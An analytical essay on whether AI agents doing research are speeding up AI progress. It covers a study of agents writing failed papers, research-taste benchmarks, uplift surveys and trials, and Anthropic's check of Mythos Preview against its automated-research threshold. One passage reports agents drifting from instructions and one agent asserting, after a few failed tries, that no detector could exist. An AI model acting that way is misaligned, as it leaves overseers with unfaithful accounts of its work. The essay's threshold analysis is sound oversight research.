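The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents first tested them on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, and treated negative results as final. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it began arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

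Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to five weaknesses: poor judgement about what publishable research requires, uncreative responses to flaws in the design, reluctance to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both final papers also exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected.

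A different model and scaffold did little better. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. That agent found a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, but the rejections were so clear that bias probably doesn't explain them. A bigger limitation is that nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. The original authors had months and far more computing power. The study therefore shows that the agents fell far short of a good conference paper, but not how they compare with people under the same limits. The unspent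 budgets suggest that more time alone wouldn't have brought the agents' papers up to that standard.

### Judging ideas before and during a project

A researcher with limited compute also has to decide which ideas are worth testing. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers in the field to score them. Other models then predicted which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, and the other models' scores were within the margin of error of chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would be right on 77%.

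The human standard is less reliable than it seems from the 77% figure. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only judgements made with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. But swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, which is hard to justify as a difference of opinion about the proposals.

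In Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments based on seven papers about language processing, and an agent attempted them. AI auditors considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke couldn't show that they were any better than the first experiment each model wrote down.

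Models also seem better at finding a topic than at working out how to study it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers researchers published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success.

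An AI reviewer can reach a correct verdict just because it tends to accept or reject most work. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 5% of the weak proposals with a standard prompt and 56% with a harsher one, but the harsher prompt also made it reject about a quarter of the good ones. The AI reviewer in the CRUX study could have had the same bias. Both papers it reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

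Anthropic's evidence on judgement in the middle of a project is more favourable, but it depends heavily on which moments the company chose. Anthropic picked 129 points in real research sessions where a member of staff had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model that could see how the session ended then compared each suggestion with what the person had done. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

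This selection favours the model, because the person's choice had already turned out badly. Anthropic says so, and uses the result to compare models with one another. On a separate set of 127 moments where the person had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time, though that selection works against them. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of comparisons at detours and 20% elsewhere, and one decision in five is a detour, it would win

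0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% ≈ 29%

overall. It would break even only if about two-thirds of decisions were detours. The real proportion is unknown, so the 64% can't support a claim that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

### Why strong and weak results can both be true

Opus 5.5 beat the experts on TasteVal, while agents running Opus 4.8 wrote two bad papers for CRUX. The difference between the models is only part of the explanation at most, though the newer one may well be better at both tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8 on TasteVal and found a multiplier of 0.84, with an interval of 0.45 to 1.78. Opus 4.8 was therefore roughly level with the best experts on TasteVal but still failed badly on open-ended questions.

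The main difference is that TasteVal returns a score after each experiment showing whether the idea helped, so the model has to do much less of the judging itself. Suppose one idea in ten works and an agent tries 20. With a reliable score, the chance of finding at least one that works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Without one, an agent that can't tell which results are good has a 10% chance of picking a working idea to report. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. The arithmetic supports this where experiments are cheap and the score is hard to game.

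Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score by hiding it on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the tasks with the score hidden, so their results might have fallen too. The models still knew that a hidden score existed and had a rough description of the goal, whereas the CRUX agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

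A model can score low on TASTE and high on TasteVal for a similar reason. TASTE requires choosing between whole projects before anyone has run any experiments. On TasteVal, testing a bad idea takes a few chip-hours, and the model can drop the idea once it gets the score. Predicting which ideas will work matters much more for changes to full-scale pretraining, because nobody can afford to try 20 of them and keep the best.

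How much this limits AI-run research depends on how much of a company's work has a usable score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development needs open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with people scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Much of that work should suit present models. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

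## From faster researchers to faster progress

AI companies have published many figures on how much more their staff produce with AI help, but very little on how much faster their models improve as a result. Extra output speeds up progress only if it amounts to more useful work per researcher (uplift) and that work makes models improve faster (the progress multiplier). The gain can shrink a great deal at each of these two steps.

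### Code output

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

The 80% figure doesn't measure how much less code there would be without Claude, since engineers would have written some of it themselves. The eightfold figure compares two periods, but it counts lines of code, and longer changes aren't necessarily more useful. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

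Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have put someone on it for that long, so counting it as four years of saved labour would greatly exaggerate its value.

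Even a true eightfold speedup in coding would produce a much smaller uplift, because engineers do other things too. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The same week's work now takes

0.6 + 0.4 / 8 = 0.65 weeks

which is an uplift of about 1.5. If coding took no time at all, the uplift would still be only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic has run into it already, as people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

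### Self-reported uplift

Surveys that ask researchers how much more they produce with AI cover the whole job, not just coding. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) got lower answers when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, most of them outside the leading AI companies. It asked separately about *speed* (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and *value* (how much more valuable AI made their work). The median gain was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on how METR phrased the value question.

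Speed overstates uplift when people take on tasks because AI has made them cheap. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speed gain for the week is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

This is almost the same as Anthropic's figure, but the academic has gained only a website that wasn't worth making before. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been answering this way. Anthropic says its estimate covers only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the website, but it admits that many respondents may not have thought about distinctions like this.

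METR's own figures are probably also too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who finish a long survey about AI may well be unusually keen on AI. METR's staff, who know the research on how badly people judge their own gains, reported the smallest increases in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

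The survey suggests that uplift is rising. On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and those who feel that AI has improved a lot may remember the older tools as worse than they were.

### Randomised trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial, which doesn't depend on people's impressions. It had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They also overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. The trial is good evidence about the tools of early 2025 and the reliability of self-reports, but the tools have improved greatly since.

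METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2 (METR, 2026). The 47 newcomers took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%.

But by then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

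If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial can miss much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and does nothing for the other eight, so it saves 18 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore considers its estimates probably a lower bound and very weak evidence about the size of the true effect.

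The trial and the surveys err in opposite directions, so an uplift between 1.2 and 4 is likely for early 2026. A figure of about 2 is easier to defend than Anthropic's 4, although Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than almost anyone else at the time. Uplift also leaves out research that AI agents do without helping a particular person, and this omission grows as companies hand agents more of the work.

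### How labour and compute combine

More productive researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues represent this with a *production function*, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields:

*R* = *F*(*L*, *K*, *E*)

Here *R* is research effort, *L* is human labour, *K* is research inference and *E* is experiment compute. The speed of software progress depends on *R* and on past progress, since later improvements may be harder to find. A better AI model produces more research labour per unit of *K*.

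Cunningham and colleagues estimate the elasticity of each input from what companies spend on it. If a dollar's worth of chips produced more research than a dollar's worth of staff, a sensible company would move money from staff to chips until the difference disappeared. At that point, an input that accounts for a third of spending has an elasticity of a third. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share holds for research effort in general, an uplift of 4 raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

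The same elasticities allow a rough split of the credit between people and chips. Staff numbers at frontier companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If experiment compute grew as fast as the stock of chips, and staff grew 2.5-fold, research effort would have tripled each year, with compute responsible for about 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This estimate excludes research inference, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public spending data.

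The calculation also assumes that elasticities stay the same when labour grows much faster than compute. They may not. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more flexible formula. With *N* for research labour, human and AI together, research effort is

*R* = (γ × *E*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × *N*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ reflects the importance of compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and research effort has a ceiling when compute is fixed, however much labour the company adds. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, the formula becomes the square-root rule, under which quadrupling labour doubles research effort.

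With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula simplifies to *R* = 2 / (1/*E* + 1/*N*). If *E* stays at 1 and *N* rises from 1 to 4, research effort rises from 1 to 1.6. Unlimited labour would raise it only to 2. The table gives results for other values of σ, again with equal weights and fixed experiment compute.

| σ | Research effort with 4× labour | With 40× labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
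| 2 (substitutes) | 2.25× | 13× | no ceiling |
| 1 (square-root rule) | 2× | 6.3× | no ceiling |
| 0.83 (mild complements) | 1.9× | 4.5× | 32× |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.6× | 1.95× | 2× |
| 0.2 (strong complements) | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |

In every row, four times the labour speeds up progress by much less than four times when experiment compute is fixed. But apart from the last two rows, the results for fourfold labour are close together, so researchers can learn little from today's uplift about what would happen with 40 times the labour. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from Forethought, discusses the case of mild complements, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That ceiling is too high to matter much for present purposes.

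People and AI systems can also be complements. The formula above adds them together as if an AI system could do any researcher's job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead treats research as complementary tasks, some of which only people can do, so those tasks hold back the rest even when chips are plentiful. Its model leaves out limits on experiment compute, so it can't be used to estimate their effect.

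### How companies use their research compute

Experiment compute is a large input to AI research. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that about $500 million of this went on the final training runs for models OpenAI released from spring 2024 to early 2025. The other 90% went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

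*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Excluding one family of video models, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12%.

These percentages measure spending, not computation. Chips often sit idle during experiments because jobs fail or wait for one another, so final training runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. The remaining 90% at OpenAI also includes generating synthetic data, so not all of it was spent on experiments.

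Experiment compute can rise even when training compute falls. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who looked only at the final training runs would credit the improvement to better software and miss the extra compute used to develop that software.

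AI workers now use a growing share of this compute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, which can't have been above 1% at the start. It may have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would still be small, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would transform the company. OpenAI adds that such figures by themselves don't measure research progress.

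Chips that run AI workers can't run experiments at the same time. Under the square-root rule, if the AI workers take a tenth of the chips that used to run experiments, the gain in research effort from an uplift of 4 falls from twofold to √(4 × 0.9), or 1.9-fold. If they take half, it falls to 1.4-fold.

AI workers can also free up chips. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses to serve customers. Together with related kernel work, this cut serving costs by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a small "draft" model that predicts the next few words for the main model to check. The resulting improvements made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

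None of this makes the main model more capable, but it could speed up research indirectly. If a company uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 30% for experiments, serving those customers with 20% fewer chips frees 12% of its total. Moving all the freed chips to research would increase experiment compute by 40%. OpenAI might prefer to use them to serve more customers, since it reports that demand is growing faster than its capacity.

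The supply of chips is not fixed for long either. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. More chips make AI help more valuable if labour and compute are complements. With σ = 0.5 and three times as much experiment compute, quadrupling labour raises research effort 2.3-fold, compared with 1.6-fold with the original amount of compute. A company that buys chips quickly could therefore see its progress multiplier rise even if its AI workers do not improve.

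### Whether labour can replace compute

There are plausible arguments on both sides about σ. Better researchers waste less compute, because they choose experiments more carefully, learn more from small runs and catch bugs before a run starts. For example, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best experts to match their results. On the other hand, a company still has to test a promising change at close to full scale, which takes a lot of compute no matter how good the researchers' thinking is.

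Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well into the range for substitutes.

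They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, rather than compute in general. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

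The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside its final training runs as on them, although the two sources may define research compute differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would bias the estimates only if the true ratio changed over time.

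The headcounts also cover all employees, including sales and operations staff. The same 27 observations produce estimates on opposite sides of 1, so the study gives little reason to prefer any row of the table above.

### Anthropic's conversion

Anthropic has gone further than other companies in estimating how much uplift speeds up progress. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, it combined the fourfold uplift from its staff poll with its best estimates of the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers' output, and got a progress multiplier below 2. Anthropic says the multiplier is so much smaller than the uplift partly because promising ideas must be tested at scale, which takes compute. It also expects returns to research effort to diminish over time, so that doubling either staff or productivity would produce far less than twice the progress.

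The system card leaves out the elasticity, how Anthropic estimated it, and the multiplier itself. It does state that a multiplier of 2 would require roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40. That makes it possible to work backwards. If the elasticity is the same at every level of uplift, then 40 raised to the power of the elasticity equals 2, so the elasticity is

ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

and the multiplier at an uplift of 4 is 4^0.19, or about 1.3. "Roughly" leaves some room here. If a doubling needed an uplift of only 20, the multiplier would be about 1.4, and if it needed 80, about 1.25.

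But if labour and compute are complements, the elasticity would fall as uplift rises. In the table above, σ = 0.5 gives a 1.95-fold gain with 40 times the labour, which almost exactly matches Anthropic's statement, and a 1.6-fold gain with four times the labour. Anthropic's published remarks are therefore compatible with a multiplier of 1.3 or 1.6, and outsiders can't tell which is closer without knowing the elasticity.

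It is also unclear whether "overall progress" includes the growth in training compute. It probably does, because Anthropic was testing whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress in general. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than the overall figure. For example, if software would have supplied half of all progress without AI help, software progress must be 1.6 times as fast to produce an overall multiplier of 1.3.

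All these figures start from a self-reported uplift of 4, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. With an uplift of 2 and an elasticity of 0.19, the multiplier is only about 1.14.

### AI's share of the gain

A progress multiplier leads directly to a share of the credit. Suppose software progress runs *m* times as fast with AI help as without it. In the same period without AI, the company would have made 1/*m* of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The part that depends on AI is therefore

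1 − 1/*m*

If *m* is 1.2, AI accounts for 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%, of software progress. AI's share of the whole gain is that figure multiplied by software's share, which is 44% if training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, and 62% if software efficiency grows tenfold instead.

| *m* for software progress | AI's share of software progress | Share of the whole gain if software supplies 44% | Share if software supplies 62% |
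|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 7% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 15% | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 22% | 31% |
| 4 | 75% | 33% | 47% |

So AI can write 80% of a company's code while accounting for less than a tenth of the improvement in its models. Treating Anthropic's fourfold uplift as a progress multiplier would put AI's share of the total gain at 33% to 47%, which is several times too high if the true multiplier is closer to 1.2.

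The value of 1.2 is illustrative but reasonable for models that companies developed between early 2025 and early 2026. The median respondent in METR's survey reported an uplift of 1.3 at the start of that period and 2 at the end. These uplifts give multipliers of about 1.1 and 1.3 with an elasticity of a third, and about 1.1 and 1.4 with the square-root rule. The relevant *m* is an average over the months of a model's development, so using the uplift on its release date would overstate *m*. *m* is probably larger for the models that companies are building in late 2026, because their researchers use much better AI systems.

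AI's share of the gain depends heavily on what Anthropic's multiplier of 1.3 applies to, which is unclear. If it applies to all progress, AI accounts for 23% of the whole gain. If it applies only to software progress, AI accounts for 23% of the software part, which is 10% to 14% of the whole.

The formula overstates AI's share if *m* measures the speedup in research and part of the measured software progress didn't come from new research. Forethought estimates that about half of measured software progress depended on growing compute, which got more out of existing inventions. If research ran 1.2 times as fast, only the other half would speed up, so software progress as a whole would run 1.1 times as fast. AI's share of the whole gain would then be about 4% to 6%, instead of 7% to 10%.

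A multiplier that covers only software progress understates AI's contribution in one respect, because it leaves out savings that count as extra training compute, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time.

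## Testing whether AI research caused the recent acceleration

Researchers can use uplift and elasticities to estimate how much AI help should speed up progress. They can also check whether capability scores have started climbing faster, as they should have if AI systems had doubled the pace of progress. Faster progress wouldn't be enough to show that AI research was the cause, because extra compute or a good human idea can have the same effect.

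### Whether progress has sped up

The most careful public test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which covers four measures of capability. Two are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

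For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores over time, from the simplest, a straight line, which means constant progress, to the most extreme, a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Flexible curves tend to fit past scores well whether or not they reflect a real trend, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the scores of the earliest AI models, checked how well it predicted scores over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process.

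On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted worse than curves that allowed for faster recent progress. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs roughly two to three times as fast. But several other upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the test can't establish a precise rate. It also can't show whether the pace changed once, as the two lines imply, or is still rising.

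The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on these conditions. The index also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

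The timing makes AI-run research an unlikely cause of this acceleration. Companies released the first reasoning models in 2024, so they developed them with weaker AI tools than those that slowed down experienced developers in METR's early-2025 trial. A training method that people invented, together with the compute that companies then put into reinforcement learning and longer answers, is enough to explain the acceleration. AI systems could have contributed much more to models developed in 2026, when agents were already doing a lot of the work inside the companies. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case.

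### How Anthropic measures its pace

Anthropic has to look for AI-driven acceleration under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A model crosses the policy's threshold for automated research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, which Anthropic describes as roughly two years of progress in one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, not acceleration from hiring people or buying chips.

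Anthropic starts by measuring overall progress. If capability isn't improving faster than before, the company reasons, AI is very unlikely to be making it improve faster. This is sensible, but AI could speed up research without changing the trend. For example, if research were getting harder and progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace, AI help that doubled the pace would only bring it back to the old one.

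The measure is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Both indices use item response theory, a statistical method for comparing test-takers who answered different questions. In the version that Epoch AI used for its mathematics index, the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

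σ(*a*ⱼ × (θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ converts any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a*ⱼ is 1, the chance is 88% for a model 2 units above the question's difficulty, 98% for one 4 units above, and 99% for one 5 units above. The abilities and difficulties are chosen to best match all the known scores together, so two models can be compared even if they took mostly different tests.

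The example also shows why easy tests are poor at measuring strong models, because an extra unit of ability raises the score by only one percentage point. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left its score uncertain. Anthropic also notes that only a few models and benchmarks link its internal results to the public ones.

Anthropic looked for a change of pace by plotting the AECI score of each Claude model that had set a new high. It chose one model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A *slope ratio* of 1 means the pace did not change, and 2 means it doubled. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

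### How solid the bend is

The range is wide because few models come after each breakpoint. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. In the second case, however, the line after the break covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Over such a short period, the calculated pace depends heavily on the announcement date. A gain of 8 points in two months is a pace of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the pace would have been 32. Its staff were already using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so it isn't obvious which date to use.

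Anthropic later made a simpler comparison that is less sensitive to this. It fitted a single line to eight frontier Claude models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that rate, a gain of 5.8 points would take about five months.

Anthropic checked the bend in several ways. It refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, to estimate the uncertainty in each score. It removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the slope ratio depended on them. It also rebuilt the index at each earlier release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out.

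After these checks, Anthropic was confident that the trend had bent upwards, but not about how much. It says the ratio was relatively stable under the removals, yet concludes that the size of the bend depends significantly on the data and method. Without the ratios from the individual checks, outsiders can't tell whether any reasonable version of the analysis gives a ratio close to 1. Anthropic is most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because the index contains whatever tests the company regularly tracks, and a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look weaker or stronger.

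### Anthropic's case that people caused it

Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that AI didn't double its pace of progress. The most direct is that the people behind the gains it could identify confirmed in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can support least in public, because the research is secret, although it gave external reviewers more detail. Readers can't check what the advances were or how much of the acceleration they explain.

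Even accurate interviews wouldn't fully answer the question. A researcher can remember having an idea without knowing how much longer the model would have taken if people had written all the code and traced every crash themselves. That kind of AI help is spread over the whole project, so Anthropic might miss it by asking about particular advances.

Anthropic also argues that the slope measures past progress, while the threshold concerns future progress. Any AI help in developing Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so even if AI had caused the bend, Mythos Preview would not have been responsible. Readers can check this reasoning, and it is correct, but it doesn't show that people caused the bend. If earlier models had caused it, that would be a reason for more concern about Mythos Preview, which was a much better research assistant than they were.

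The gap between uplift and progress is a better argument. By Anthropic's conversion, even the fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview would not double the pace of progress, and earlier models presumably helped less. But the conversion depends on an unpublished elasticity. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a true fourfold uplift would speed up overall progress about 1.75-fold. If that relationship held at higher levels, a five- to sixfold uplift would double the pace, whereas Anthropic thinks it would take about a 40-fold uplift.

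Anthropic's remaining reason is that when it investigated early claims of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, the model's contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had carried out a person's approach, and in others it became unclear who deserved the credit once Anthropic reconstructed the timeline. These findings are useful evidence about how staff overestimate AI contributions, but weak evidence about the bend, because the claims concern work done after Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it followed up only positive claims. That procedure would miss any AI contribution that staff had overlooked or underestimated. Readers can't check the individual cases.

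A doubling due to AI looks unlikely, mainly because the uplift from earlier models was probably too small. But if AI help had made progress 1.5 times as fast, a third of the progress would have depended on AI, and Anthropic would still have been right to say that its model hadn't crossed the threshold.

### The missing figure for training compute

The four reasons don't show how much of the jump came from a larger training run, and that share remains unknown because Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much training compute it used for Mythos Preview or its predecessors.

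It wouldn't have taken an enormous increase. If the AECI rises by 6.5 points for each factor of *e* in effective compute, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the ECI, the 5.8 points above the trend correspond to

*e*^(5.8/6.5) ≈ 2.4

A training run 2.4 times as large as Anthropic's earlier trend implied could therefore have produced the whole excess without any speedup in research. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview is part of a new tier of models larger than Opus. That makes this explanation plausible but doesn't establish how much compute Anthropic used.

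A larger run would also fit what the interviewees said, since their advances may have been scale-dependent improvements that made scaling up worthwhile. More compute for experiments may also have sped up the research itself, and Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to growth in research compute.

### Whether the jump started a faster trend

Critics worried mainly about what might follow the jump. Mythos Preview had made about six months' worth of progress in two. If this was the start of an improvement loop, later models would keep pulling further ahead of the old trend. One extrapolation assumed a threefold speedup, near the middle of Anthropic's range, so that METR's time horizon would double every month instead of every three. At that rate, by the end of 2026 models would have been able to complete tasks that take a person several years. The extrapolation was meant as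 a possibility to take seriously, not a prediction, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

The next two Claude models offered little support for this view. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and scored about 1 point above the old trend, which was within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 was also on the old trend. But both models were less capable than Mythos Preview, so neither was a good test of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving. Nine days was also far too short for Mythos Preview to have had its full effect on Opus 4.7.

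Claude Mythos 5 provided a better test on 9 June, because it did advance the frontier. Anthropic gives it an AECI score of 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. That is a gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks. The different slopes imply these gains over the same period:

| Pace after Mythos Preview | Expected gain by 9 June |
|---|---|
| 13.6 points a year (the old trend) | 2.3 points |
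| 28.8 points a year (break at Opus 4.5) | 5.0 points |
| 67.4 points a year (break at Opus 4.6) | 11.6 points |

Anthropic interprets this as a single step up followed by progress at the old pace, and considers it inconsistent with compounding gains. The central estimates fit this almost exactly, but the 95% ranges are wide: 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5 and 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview. The top of Mythos 5's range is 9.2 points above the bottom of Mythos Preview's, so the steepest pace looks very unlikely, while a gain of 5 points is well within the uncertainty. The result is therefore good evidence against an explosive speedup, but only weak evidence against progress that stayed nearly twice as fast.

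A single jump in the trend doesn't rule out AI as the cause either. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, better agents produce a burst of progress and then run out of improvements within their reach. The trend would jump and then return to its old slope, as Anthropic observed. The trend alone can't distinguish this from a jump caused by human research or compute, so we would need evidence about how the company made the AI model.

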